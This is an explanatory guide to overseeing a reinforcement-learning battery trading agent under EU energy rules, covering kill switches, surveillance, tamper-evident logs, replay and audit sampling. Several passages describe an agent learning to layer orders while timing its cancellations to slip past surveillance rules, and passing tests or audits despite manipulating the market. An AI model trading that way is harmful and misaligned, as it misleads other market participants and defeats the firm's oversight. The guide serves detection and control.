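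RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor algorithms in real time. The risk function may be an outside contractor, but it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. Nord Pool's report recommends that spot traders monitor an algorithm adequately, with access to the kill function, for as long as it is active. It allows a firm without a night desk to hire someone else to do this, although the firm stays responsible. The contract should let that person stop the agent without first contacting the firm.

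### Looking for market abuse

An agent can pass every technical check while it manipulates the market. Staff therefore look for market abuse in patterns across many orders, usually after the event. According to Nord Pool's report, surveillance after the event is reasonable in most cases because REMIT does not require it in real time. But delay does more harm with an agent than with a trader, because an agent that layers 20 times a day will have done so 140 times before a weekly review. The example firm runs its surveillance rules every night, and an analyst reads the alerts the next morning.

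Retraining complicates this work. RTS 6 requires investment firms' surveillance systems to be adaptable to changes in the firm's strategy. It also requires firms to review at least once a year whether the systems' settings produce too many false alerts or miss real abuse. Annual reviews are too infrequent for an agent that gets a new policy every week. If a new policy cancels its orders after 70 seconds instead of 50, a layering rule that flags only orders cancelled within 60 seconds will stop producing alerts, even though the agent's conduct has not improved. The analyst should therefore investigate a sudden fall in alerts after a release as well as a sudden rise.

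Article 15(2) of REMIT (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) also requires some firms to report what they find. The duty applies to firms that professionally execute transactions under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, the EU's law on abuse in financial markets, and also trade energy products that are not financial instruments. ACER counts trading on a firm's own account as executing transactions. The example agent's firm trades only spot power, so Article 15(2) does not cover it, but it could if the firm began trading power futures.

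A firm with this duty must notify ACER and the national regulator when it reasonably suspects insider trading, manipulation or a failure to publish inside information. The suspicion may concern the firm's own orders or those of another firm. The firm must report without further delay, and within four weeks of becoming aware of the suspicious event. According to ACER's guidance, the four weeks start when someone establishes that the event is suspicious, not when the software raises an alert. If an agent layers orders on Monday, the software raises an alert on Tuesday and an analyst recognises the pattern on Thursday, the four weeks start on Thursday. A firm could abuse this rule by leaving alerts unread, so Nord Pool's report recommends internal deadlines that run from the event.

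The firm must also protect surveillance staff from conflicts of interest, such as when suspicious orders come from the desk's most profitable agent. According to Linklaters' summary of ACER's first surveillance reports, the weaknesses included missing surveillance systems and managers' undue influence on whether and how staff reported suspicious orders. In the example firm, compliance decides whether to report, and the head of the trading desk has no say.

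Exchanges must report suspicious orders even where the trading firm has no duty to do so. ACER (2026) found that exchanges and brokers sent 204 such reports in 2025, twice as many as the year before, but relied too much on basic monitoring tools. A firm should therefore not assume its agent has behaved well because it has heard nothing from the exchange. ACER (2026) also reports that it and national regulators were reviewing 453 cases of possible breaches at the end of June 2026.

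More of this surveillance will probably become automatic. In a vote at an ACER (2026) workshop, 73% of 70 participants agreed that algorithmic trading needs more automated surveillance, including with AI. Nord Pool's report still recommends that a person analyse the alerts, because software can detect a pattern of cancellations more easily than it can determine whether there was a legitimate reason for it.

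### Four ways to stop

The kill function is the most drastic way to stop the agent. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says that a firm doesn't need a single button for all its systems. It may combine switches and procedures, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures that limit market disorder, which matter more for a large utility than for one battery. To withdraw only the agent's orders, the firm has to know which orders are the agent's. Otherwise it might also cancel orders a trader has placed by hand to cover the agent's sales.

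The suspend function is milder because it leaves existing orders in the market. An operator presence control, or dead-man's switch, prompts the person on duty at regular intervals to confirm their presence, and stops the agent if nobody responds. Returning to an earlier version replaces the policy and lets trading continue.

| Method | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kill function | The agent's orders are wrong or may mislead others | Nobody covers what the agent has already sold |
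| Suspend function | The existing orders are sound, but the desk needs time to check something | The price moves and someone accepts an outdated order |
| Periodic confirmation | The agent might otherwise trade unattended | The operator confirms without looking, or the agent stops when nobody is there to take over |
| Earlier version | The latest release caused the fault | The old policy inherits positions it would not have taken |

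Suppose the desk suspends the agent while it has 12.5 MWh on offer at €120/MWh. A power station then fails and the price rises to €400/MWh. Another firm will take the offer immediately, and the battery's owner will earn €3,500 less than it could have at the new price. Someone therefore has to watch the orders a suspended agent leaves in the market and cancel them if the price moves, unless the firm has inside information that means it may not cancel them.

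The interval between periodic confirmations determines how much the agent can do unattended. At its limit of 60 messages a minute, the example agent could send 900 in a quarter of an hour. A shorter interval reduces this number but makes the operator more likely to click by habit. Instead of clicking, the operator could be required to enter the agent's current net position, which they can only find by looking at the screen.

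Nord Pool's report stresses that staff must be able to trigger the kill function remotely or through a robust back-up, even if they lose their internet connection. It also recommends clearly assigning who may trigger it, since an agent can do a lot of harm while managers confer. In the example firm, the trader on duty, the risk manager and the compliance officer can each stop the agent alone, but none of them can restart it alone.

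The firm needs to practise stopping the agent, but an order placed in the live market only to be cancelled is not a genuine order. Most tests should therefore use the exchange's test system. When the firm tests the live connection, it should use a small order that it wants filled.

### What stopping costs

Stopping the software does not cancel the trades it has already made. Suppose that at 17:00 the battery is nearly empty and the agent has sold 40 MW for the quarter-hour from 18:00. It was going to buy the energy in the next half-hour, but the trader triggers the kill function and the purchase never happens. At 18:00 the firm is short of

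$$40\ \text{MW}\times 0.25\ \text{h}=10\ \text{MWh}$$

If the market price was €120 per MWh and the imbalance price is €520 per MWh, the firm pays €5,200 for 10 MWh it could have bought for €1,200. Leaving the sale uncovered therefore costs an extra €4,000 for one quarter-hour, or €16,000 for four such quarter-hours.

The possible €4,000 loss should not make traders hesitate to stop a faulty agent. An agent that sold a full battery at €60 per MWh below the market price, roughly the edge of its price collar, would lose €6,000, and it could then buy the energy back at too high a price and start again. A trader can also avoid the €4,000 loss by buying the missing 10 MWh by hand. To help the trader do this, the kill function should automatically show the desk every open position and when trading in each product closes. The system that operates the battery must also keep running to deliver whatever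 the agent has properly sold.

The cost is harder to avoid if the agent stops at 03:00 because nobody confirmed they were there. One answer is a simple back-up program that only closes open positions, using the exchange's record of trades instead of the agent's. The program also counts as an algorithm under REMIT, so the firm has to test and control it, but fixed rules for buying back 10 MWh are much easier to check than a neural network. RTS 6 requires investment firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without causing disorder.

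### What a person can oversee

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three forms that human oversight of an automated system usually takes. A person can approve each decision, monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong, or set its objectives and review overall results.

Having a person approve each order is impractical for the example agent. If it makes one trade in each of the day's 96 products and sends 14 messages per trade, someone has to approve 1,344 messages a day. At ten seconds each, that takes 3.7 hours, spread over day and night. Messages come in bursts, and at 60 a minute the firm would need ten people approving at once. The order book would also change while they decided. In five days of February 2026, Nord Pool counted about 87 million updates to the buy side of the Danish and German order books, around 200 a second. Individual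 approval is practical only for rare decisions, such as switching to the wider price collar during a price spike.

A supervisor who can stop the agent is useful against faults that last longer than the supervisor's reaction time. If a trader needs two minutes to notice a problem, understand it and act, the agent can send 120 messages in the meantime. Limits set in advance determine how much damage those messages can do. These limits act at the speed of the software, but they cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. A firm therefore needs both limits to contain the damage in the first few minutes and a supervisor to handle unforeseen problems that last longer.

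Supervisors may not do this well, because people tend to rely too much on automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also covers a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Errors of omission are the greater danger on a trading desk, where supervisors can take a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

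None of these experiments involved electricity traders, and a firm could not apply their figures to its own desk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that the effect of time pressure is unclear. But the bias has appeared in several kinds of work, so a firm should assume that its traders have it until it has evidence that they don't.

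The firm can test whether a monitoring dashboard misleads traders by counting how often they abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong one from the system. *Stuck on Suggestions* takes this method from an earlier review. The firm shows a trader recordings of the agent's trading, some with faults, and asks whether to stop the agent. The trader then sees a dashboard that wrongly reports normal operation and answers again. If the trader was right to stop the agent in ten cases and changes their mind in three, the dashboard has misled them in 30% of those cases.

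*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that asking people for their own judgement before showing them the system's answer also reduces overreliance. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the system's output is much easier than doing the task alone. A trader can't easily check a message that the agent is selling "because evening prices look favourable". If the screen instead shows that the agent has sold 10 MWh for 18:00 and the battery holds 2 MWh, the trader can see at once that 8 MWh are missing.

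Traders' skills also fade when they stop trading by hand. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* among works showing that automation often erodes people's ability to catch what the machine misses. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that operators increasingly become supervisors as a system does more by itself. A trader who has not bought power by hand for a year may struggle to cover a 40 MW sale in half an hour. The example firm therefore stops the agent for one planned afternoon a month and has its traders run the battery themselves.

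### From the alarm to the restart

Nord Pool's report gives a ten-step procedure for erroneous orders in continuous markets. The firm cancels the order, stops trading if necessary, decides whether the error is inside information that it must publish, and then resumes trading. The checks for manipulation and the investigation come after that. This sequence suits a trader who has mistyped a number, but an agent is likely to repeat its mistake. People can therefore resume trading before the investigation, but the agent should stay off until someone has found the cause.

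Suppose the price forecast stops updating at 16:40 and the agent keeps trading on the old figures. The alarm for an unchanged forecast sounds at 17:00, when the agent has the uncovered 40 MW sale described above.

| Time | Action | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 17:01 | Triggers the kill function and checks on the exchange's own screen that no orders remain | Trader on duty |
| 17:05 | Lists the open positions and calls risk and compliance | Trader on duty |
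| 17:10 | Decides whether the firm has to publish anything before it trades | Compliance officer on call |
| 17:15 | Buys 10 MWh by hand for the quarter-hour from 18:00 | Trader on duty |
| 17:20 | Copies the logs, the settings and the policy before anyone changes them | IT |
| Same evening | Estimates the loss and informs the senior manager | Risk manager |
| Next morning | Examines the agent's orders since 16:40 for misleading signals, and reports them if the firm has a duty to do so | Compliance |
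| Within a week | Finds the cause, repairs it and writes a test that would have caught it | Developers |
| Before the restart | Repeats the new test and checks the repair independently | Risk |
| Restart | Authorises the agent to trade at 5 MW, and later at full size | Designated senior manager |

The trader makes the first decision alone. Someone other than the people who repair the fault approves the restart. Each task needs a deputy. RTS 6 requires investment firms to test periodically whether the staff needed in an emergency can reach each other outside trading hours. A spot trader can run the same kind of test by calling the compliance officer at 22:00 once a quarter.

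The investigators should find out whether the policy was at fault. They can do this by rerunning the frozen policy with the correct forecast. If it then places sensible orders, the firm can keep the policy but needs to repair the data feed and make the software reject old forecasts. If it still places bad orders, the developers have to change the policy, which has to go through testing and approval again.

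The incident can also affect later policies through the training data. The agent's records from 16:40 to 17:00 pair an old forecast with new prices, and developers should correct or remove them before retraining. Otherwise, the agent would be trained on them as if they were normal trading, and if it happened to make money in those 20 minutes, the new policy could learn to repeat what it did. The firm should also not release a new policy until the investigation is over, because a second change would make it harder to tell whether the repair had worked.

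## Keeping records and auditing the agent

After the forecast failure, investigators could rerun the policy with correct data only because the firm had kept the policy and its inputs. People outside the firm usually ask questions later. Nord Pool (2024) reports that its market surveillance team took an average of 23 days to investigate a case, by which time the example agent would have had at least three new policies. The Finnish regulator took two years to reach its conclusion on Kinect Energy's offer, and in that time the agent would have been retrained about 100 times.

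In its best-practice report, Nord Pool recommends that firms keep records detailed enough to reconstruct which version of the algorithm was active at a given moment and who approved it. A version includes the trading parameters, the strategy and the information the algorithm uses. Nord Pool also recommends a change log that records when each update happened, what changed, why, who made the change and who approved it.

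For hand-written software, an auditor can answer most of these questions from the version control system. That system is much less useful for the example agent, because a log entry such as "weekly retraining on new data" would be true of all 52 updates in a year.

### What to record beyond the code

The first five rows of the table list records the firm makes once for each policy, and the other four list records of what happens in live trading.

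| Record | Entry for the example agent | What the firm cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that training produced, with its hash | Rerun the policy |
| Training data | A fixed copy of the data up to Sunday, with the time each item became available | Show that the policy did not learn from inside information |
| Reward | The formula, with battery wear at €10 per MWh, and any penalties | Show what the developers asked the policy to achieve |
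| Random seeds | The number that started the random-number generator for each of the 20 candidates | Repeat the training |
| Software environment | A packaged copy of the program, its libraries and its settings, and the type of processor | Rule out a software difference when a rerun gives another result |
| Live inputs | The order book, battery charge, forecast and existing trades, exactly as the policy received them | Show what information the agent had at 16:40 |
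| Raw output | Sell 15 MWh at €120 or better | Separate the policy's decision from the effect of the controls |
| Changes by the controls | Volume cut to 12.5 MWh, and the limit that applied | Notice a policy that depends on its limits |
| Human interventions | Who stopped or restarted the agent or changed a limit, when and why | Tell a trader's action from the agent's |

A trained model that forecasts prices needs its own version records. For AI-based forecasts, for example, Nord Pool's newsletter recommends documenting how the firm generates them, how the algorithm uses them, and details of the AI model. A firm that trains or instructs a language model should also keep the prompts, as FERC staff advise, according to Baker Botts.

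Nord Pool's report suggests that a firm may not need its own log of orders and trades if it can get one from the exchange. That is reasonable for orders that reach the exchange, but the exchange has no record of orders that the firm's controls block, or of times when the agent considered an order and decided to wait. Both can matter in an investigation. If a policy tried to sell power from an empty battery 40 times in a week and the controls blocked every attempt, the exchange's log would show none of them.

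Storage is cheap enough to record everything. If the agent considers 10,000 possible orders a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, the records take up 200 megabytes a day, or about 365 gigabytes over the five years for which REMIT requires records, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training data take more space if the firm copies a year of order-book data every week. The firm can instead keep one append-only dataset and note which entries each policy used. When a data supplier corrects a figure, the software should add the correction without overwriting the original, since the agent may have traded on the original.

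Human interventions are the hardest to record reliably. An empty log may mean that nobody intervened or that someone intervened without recording it. The firm can remove this doubt by letting people change limits only through software that records each change before applying it.

### Tracing one order back to its approval

Suppose that eight months later a regulator asks about the agent's sale of 20 MW at €120 for delivery from 18:00 to 18:15. At the time of the sale, the agent was using policy 41, which came from a routine weekly retraining and had policy 31 as its approved baseline. The firm can work backwards from the sale through its records.

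| Step | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exchange's report to ACER | The sale of 20 MW at €120 and the exchange's order number |
| 2 | The firm's order log | The same order number, the firm's own decision number, and an order for 50 MW sent at 16:40:03 |
| 3 | The control log | A recommendation of 15 MWh, which the volume limit cut to 12.5 MWh |
| 4 | The decision record | A highest bid of €118, a lowest offer of €122, 60 MWh in the battery, no existing trades for that period, and the hash of the policy |
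| 5 | The release log | The hash of policy 41, which the live server loaded at 12:04 on Monday |
| 6 | The weekly authorisation | The manager's name and the test results, including a 7% difference from the baseline's decisions |
| 7 | The approval file for policy 31 | The test report, the reward, the approved retraining procedure and five signatures |

The trace depends on each record sharing a number with the next. If the order log lacks the exchange's order number, someone has to match orders by time and price, which is unreliable when the agent sends several similar orders in a minute. The algorithm identifier that exchanges must report from October 2027 will identify the agent but not necessarily the policy, so the firm will still need the hash at step 4.

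The software should write the hash of the loaded policy into every decision record. If the manager authorised policy 41 at 12:00 and the server loaded it at 12:04, orders sent at 12:02 came from policy 40, but a firm that inferred the version from the authorisation time would attribute them to policy 41.

Mismatched clocks can cause a similar error. If the firm's clock runs two seconds behind the exchange's, a price cut the agent made one second after a trade will appear to have been made one second before it. In a layering case, it matters a great deal whether the agent cancelled its buy orders before or after its own sale. The firm should therefore synchronise its clock with the exchange's and store both the firm's and the exchange's times for each message.

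### Why a replay can give a different order

Rerunning a frozen policy on its logged inputs should produce the original order. When it doesn't, the most common reason is an incomplete log. The log may contain only the trades, while the policy used a value the software calculated from them, such as the average price of the last ten minutes. Some policies also carry information from one decision to the next, so reproducing an order placed at 16:40 requires the policy's internal state at that moment as well as its inputs.

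Randomness is another cause. Suppose a policy chooses €120 with a probability of 60% and €121 with a probability of 40%. To reproduce the choice, the firm needs the random number that the software drew. The seed alone reproduces that number only if the software repeats every earlier draw in the same order, so one extra draw after a restart changes every later number.

It can be impossible to reproduce an order even from complete logs, because computers round numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, and a different processor or software library may combine those parts in a different sequence. The difference is usually harmless, but if the policy scores selling and waiting almost equally, it can turn a sale into no order.

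Repeating the training is much harder than repeating a decision. Training makes millions of small adjustments, each depending on the one before, so an early rounding difference can make the final policy noticeably different. The firm should therefore store the weights and not rely on recreating them from the data, code and seed. The training records are still worth keeping as evidence of how the developers made the policy.

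For each individual decision, the firm should store the inputs as the policy received them, any internal state and random draws, and the raw output. The raw output records what the policy recommended, and the firm can check that record by replaying the decision. A matching replay is good evidence that the log is complete. The firm should explain any mismatch, but a mismatch does not prove that anyone has altered the log.

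This check is best run the same night. The firm can replay the day's 10,000 decisions on a second machine and list those where the action differs or the price is off by more than a cent. If a missing input causes 300 mismatches, developers can add it to the log the next day. If the firm first tries a replay when a regulator asks three years later, nobody can recover the missing data.

### Revealing changes to the records

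Records are weak evidence if the people under investigation could have edited them. According to the law firm Foley, US prosecutors have charged a former employee of the investment firm Two Sigma with fraud over unauthorised changes to its models. When Two Sigma discovered the scheme, the employee allegedly changed the models' parameters again to hide the earlier changes. Anyone with access to the parameters of an electricity trading agent could edit them just as easily.

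Hashes, which already identify each approved policy, can also protect a log. Because a log grows all day, software links its entries in a chain:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i)$$

Each entry in the log has a hash calculated from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 500 of 10,000, its hash no longer matches its content. Recalculating that hash makes the next one wrong, so they would have to recalculate every hash to the end of the log.

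Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all 9,501 hashes from entry 500 onwards. The firm can make this detectable by sending the last hash of each day to someone outside the trading and development teams, such as internal audit or an external time-stamping service. The altered log would then end in a different hash from the one the recipient holds. Append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them, gives further protection. The developers should not have the administrator rights to switch it off.

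Neither method ensures that the records are accurate. If faulty software writes that the battery held 60 MWh when it held 30, the false entry still gets a valid hash. The chain also remains intact if the software never records a decision. The firm can find such gaps by comparing its log with the exchange's data. If the exchange received 1,344 messages from the agent and the log contains 1,310, the 34 missing messages need an explanation.

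An intact chain does not show that a change was approved either. The live server should therefore calculate the hashes of its policy and settings every hour, and software that developers cannot edit should compare them with the approved hashes. In a case like the one prosecutors describe, this check could reveal the first unauthorised change within an hour.

### What an explanation can establish

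Nord Pool recommends in its newsletter that firms always be able to trace and explain an algorithm's actions, including the reasoning behind its orders, volumes and prices. It accepts that traders don't need to know every detail, but they should know the underlying logic and assumptions and be able to produce documentation of both. ESMA, in its briefing on financial trading, also expects algorithms to be explainable. CMS remarks that many AI tools may not be.

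For a weighted sum like the one Abate and colleagues used, the explanation is exact, since anyone can multiply each input by its weight. A neural network needs an indirect method. One widely used method, the Shapley value, divides the difference between the policy's output and its output in a typical situation among the inputs. Suppose the example policy recommends selling 2 MWh when both its price forecast and the battery's charge are typical. It recommends 8 MWh with only the actual forecast, 4 MWh with only the actual charge, and 15 MWh with both. The forecast's share is the average of what it adds before and after the charge is known:

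$$\phi_{\text{forecast}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(8-2)+(15-4)\big] = 8.5\ \text{MWh}$$

The same calculation gives the charge 4.5 MWh, and together the two account for the full difference of 13 MWh.

The result depends on what counts as typical. A high evening forecast may explain most of the sale when compared with an average hour of the year, but almost nothing when compared with other evenings, when forecasts are also high. The method also tests combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a very high forecast with an order book full of low prices. The policy's behaviour in those cases may be meaningless.

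Another approach is to fit a simple set of rules to the policy's decisions. Rules that match 92% of the decisions give compliance staff a useful overview, but the order that interests a regulator may well be among the other 8%. An explanation written afterwards by a language model is weaker still, because it can sound convincing without reflecting the calculation that led to the order.

Rerunning the policy with one input changed is usually the most useful test, because it checks a specific claim. Suppose the agent sold 12.5 MWh and then cancelled 150 MWh of buy orders, and the firm says the agent cancelled them because the price forecast fell. Investigators can rerun the decision with the old forecast. If the policy still cancels, the firm's explanation is wrong. They can then rerun the decision as if the sale had not gone through. If the policy now leaves the buy orders in place, the cancellation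 depended on the sale, as one would expect in layering.

None of these methods can establish intent, because they only measure how the policy's output responds to its inputs. To explain why training produced that response, investigators also need the reward and the training data. If these show that cancelling after a sale earned an extra €37.50 each time, investigators have a plausible account of how the agent learned to do it. They can test that account by retraining the policy without the gain and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

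### The annual review and who carries it out

Article 9 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires investment firms to assess and validate their algorithmic trading every year. The review covers the trading systems, algorithms and strategies, the governance and approval framework, business continuity arrangements, and overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, then audits the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must remedy the deficiencies.

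ESMA expects the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether the firm considers itself compliant with each relevant article. If a firm omits a required pre-trade control because it is irrelevant to its trading, the self-assessment should justify the omission. RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, but ESMA wants national authorities to assess how firms take their use of AI into account in the review.

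A firm that trades only spot power has no such annual duty. Nord Pool's report still describes Article 9 as relevant to such a firm, and recommends a regular and fairly extensive assessment of all routines and documents related to algorithms, with extra reviews when necessary.

The example agent has 52 policies a year, so a yearly review should cover more than the one in use on 31 December. It should examine the retraining procedure, the bounds each policy had to meet and a sample of the year's policies. It should also examine the weeks when a policy failed, because they show whether people followed the procedure when it was inconvenient.

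In the example firm, the risk department runs the final tests, so it partly judges its own work in the validation report. The independent check comes from internal audit, whose staff should choose their own samples, obtain order data directly from the exchange and keep their own copy of the daily hashes. They will probably need a specialist from outside the development team who can run the policy. A small firm without internal audit can hire an outside auditor. The FCA found that some financial firms had external auditors review their self-assessments, which often led to recommendations and actions that the firms then tracked.

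### Sampling decisions and changes

Suppose the auditors pick 60 of the year's decisions at random and try to trace each one from the order to the approval, including a replay. All 60 succeed. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p follows from the same formula as for breaches in simulation:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 4.9\%$$

The sample is therefore consistent with failures in almost one decision in 20. At 10,000 decisions a day, the firm could be unable to reconstruct up to 490 of them. If one of the 60 fails, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a sample of 299 decisions without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000.

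Tracing 3,000 decisions by hand is hardly practical, but software can check each one for a complete record, a valid hash and a matching replay. Auditors can then spend their time on what software cannot judge, such as whether the manager who authorised a policy had read the test results.

The auditors should draw part of the sample from the exchange's data, because a sample drawn only from the firm's log can't include orders that the log missed. The rest has to come from the log, since the exchange has no data on blocked orders or decisions to wait.

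A purely random sample also tends to miss rare events. If people intervened in 20 of a month's 300,000 decisions, a sample of 60 has only a 0.4% chance of including any of them. The auditors should examine all 20, along with the first hour after each release and the hours with extreme prices. They should report these cases separately, because the 4.9% bound applies only to the random sample.

Failures can also be concentrated in one policy. If the firm used 52 policies for a week each and has lost the weights of one, nobody can replay any decision from that week. A random sample of 60 decisions would miss that week about 31% of the time. Sampling at least one decision from each policy avoids this, and checking that all 52 files exist and match their hashes takes minutes.

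The auditors can check every change because there are few of them. They compare the hourly hashes from the live server with the change log. A hash that changed without a log entry points to an unapproved change. A log entry without a new hash may mean that the firm approved a repair but never installed it. For each change, the auditors look for answers to Nord Pool's five questions and for the evidence behind the approval. They should also check whether the people who approved the change had the authority to do so on that date.

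Finally, the auditors rerun some of the tests themselves, ideally on one policy that passed comfortably, one that only just passed and one that failed. They should use new random events in the simulator, so the results will differ slightly. If the test report gives four layering flags in 10,000 sessions and the auditors find six, chance can explain the difference. If they find 40, the original test may have used an easier set of sessions. The auditors should also try to load a policy with the wrong hash on the test server. If it starts trading, the control that should block it does not work.

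### What regulators found when they inspected firms

The most detailed public findings come from finance. For its 2025 review, the FCA read ten trading firms' latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, then requested more data and met with firms about specific areas. The self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, and most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Many inventories described each algorithm's purpose, its owner and who could operate it.

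The weaknesses were mostly in how firms' documents related to their practice. Some firms had out-of-date policies or failed to refer to key policies in their self-assessments. Others skipped parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training. Some inventories did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm, which would prevent an order from being traced to a responsible person. Poorly defined conformance testing procedures sometimes led to poor test records. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for their pre-trade and post-trade controls.

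The FCA gave each of the ten firms individual feedback and used attestations with two of them, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). An attestation is a firm's formal statement that it has done what the regulator asked. The FCA sent no further data requests between the review and September 2025.

There is less evidence from the power sector, but it supports the same conclusion. ACM's *energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed* describes a check of documents from firms that trade power and gas in the Netherlands, including financial companies. All the firms said they used pre-trade controls. Most had made an independent role responsible for approving or overseeing algorithms, but the division of duties was less clear at the others. ACM also found that firms had established procedures for developing, testing,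 approving and monitoring algorithms only to a limited extent. Some used automated checks for irregular trading, while others checked by hand and only occasionally.

ACM plans to focus its further supervision on governance, five-year record-keeping, pre-trade controls, and periodic testing and monitoring. Firms that break the rules risk a fine, according to ACM's *use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*.

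Neither regulator reports separately on learning agents or describes rerunning a firm's algorithm. Their findings are therefore good evidence about governance and documents, but much weaker evidence about how the algorithms behave. The FCA's sample of ten firms is too small to show how common each weakness is, even in finance.

### How an unsafe agent can pass the audit

Suppose the auditors trace 60 decisions without a failure, all 52 policies have an authorisation, the hashes match, and the self-assessment marks every relevant article as compliant. The agent could still be layering orders in two of its 96 products each day and cancelling them slightly too late for the firm's surveillance rule to flag them.

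If each case of layering involves four decisions, the cases account for eight of the day's 10,000 decisions. A random sample of 60 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the eight. Even then, the auditors would probably see nothing wrong, because the buy order would be within its limits, with complete inputs and an approved policy behind it. The order is misleading only in combination with the sale and the cancellations around it.

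The auditors would do better to sample whole trading sessions and read every order the agent placed in one product. A random sample of 60 sessions has a 72% chance of including at least one with layering. They can raise that chance by choosing the most profitable sessions and those in which the agent cancelled the most volume shortly after a trade on the other side of the book.

A complete, properly signed test report can still be misleading. If the simulated traders never react to the agent's orders, the tests can pass a policy that uses layering (placing orders and cancelling them before they trade, to mislead other traders). Auditors should therefore run the tests themselves on a policy that developers deliberately built to manipulate the market, and check that it fails.

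An audit of documents can also judge a firm too harshly. The FCA found firms that tested their algorithms but had no formal written testing procedures. Such a firm may run a safer agent than one with complete records and a poor simulator, although it will struggle to prove it. The audit report should therefore conclude separately on whether the firm can reconstruct its trading and whether that trading was acceptable. If the auditors find the trading unacceptable, they need direct access to senior management, because the head of a profitable desk has little reason to stop the agent.
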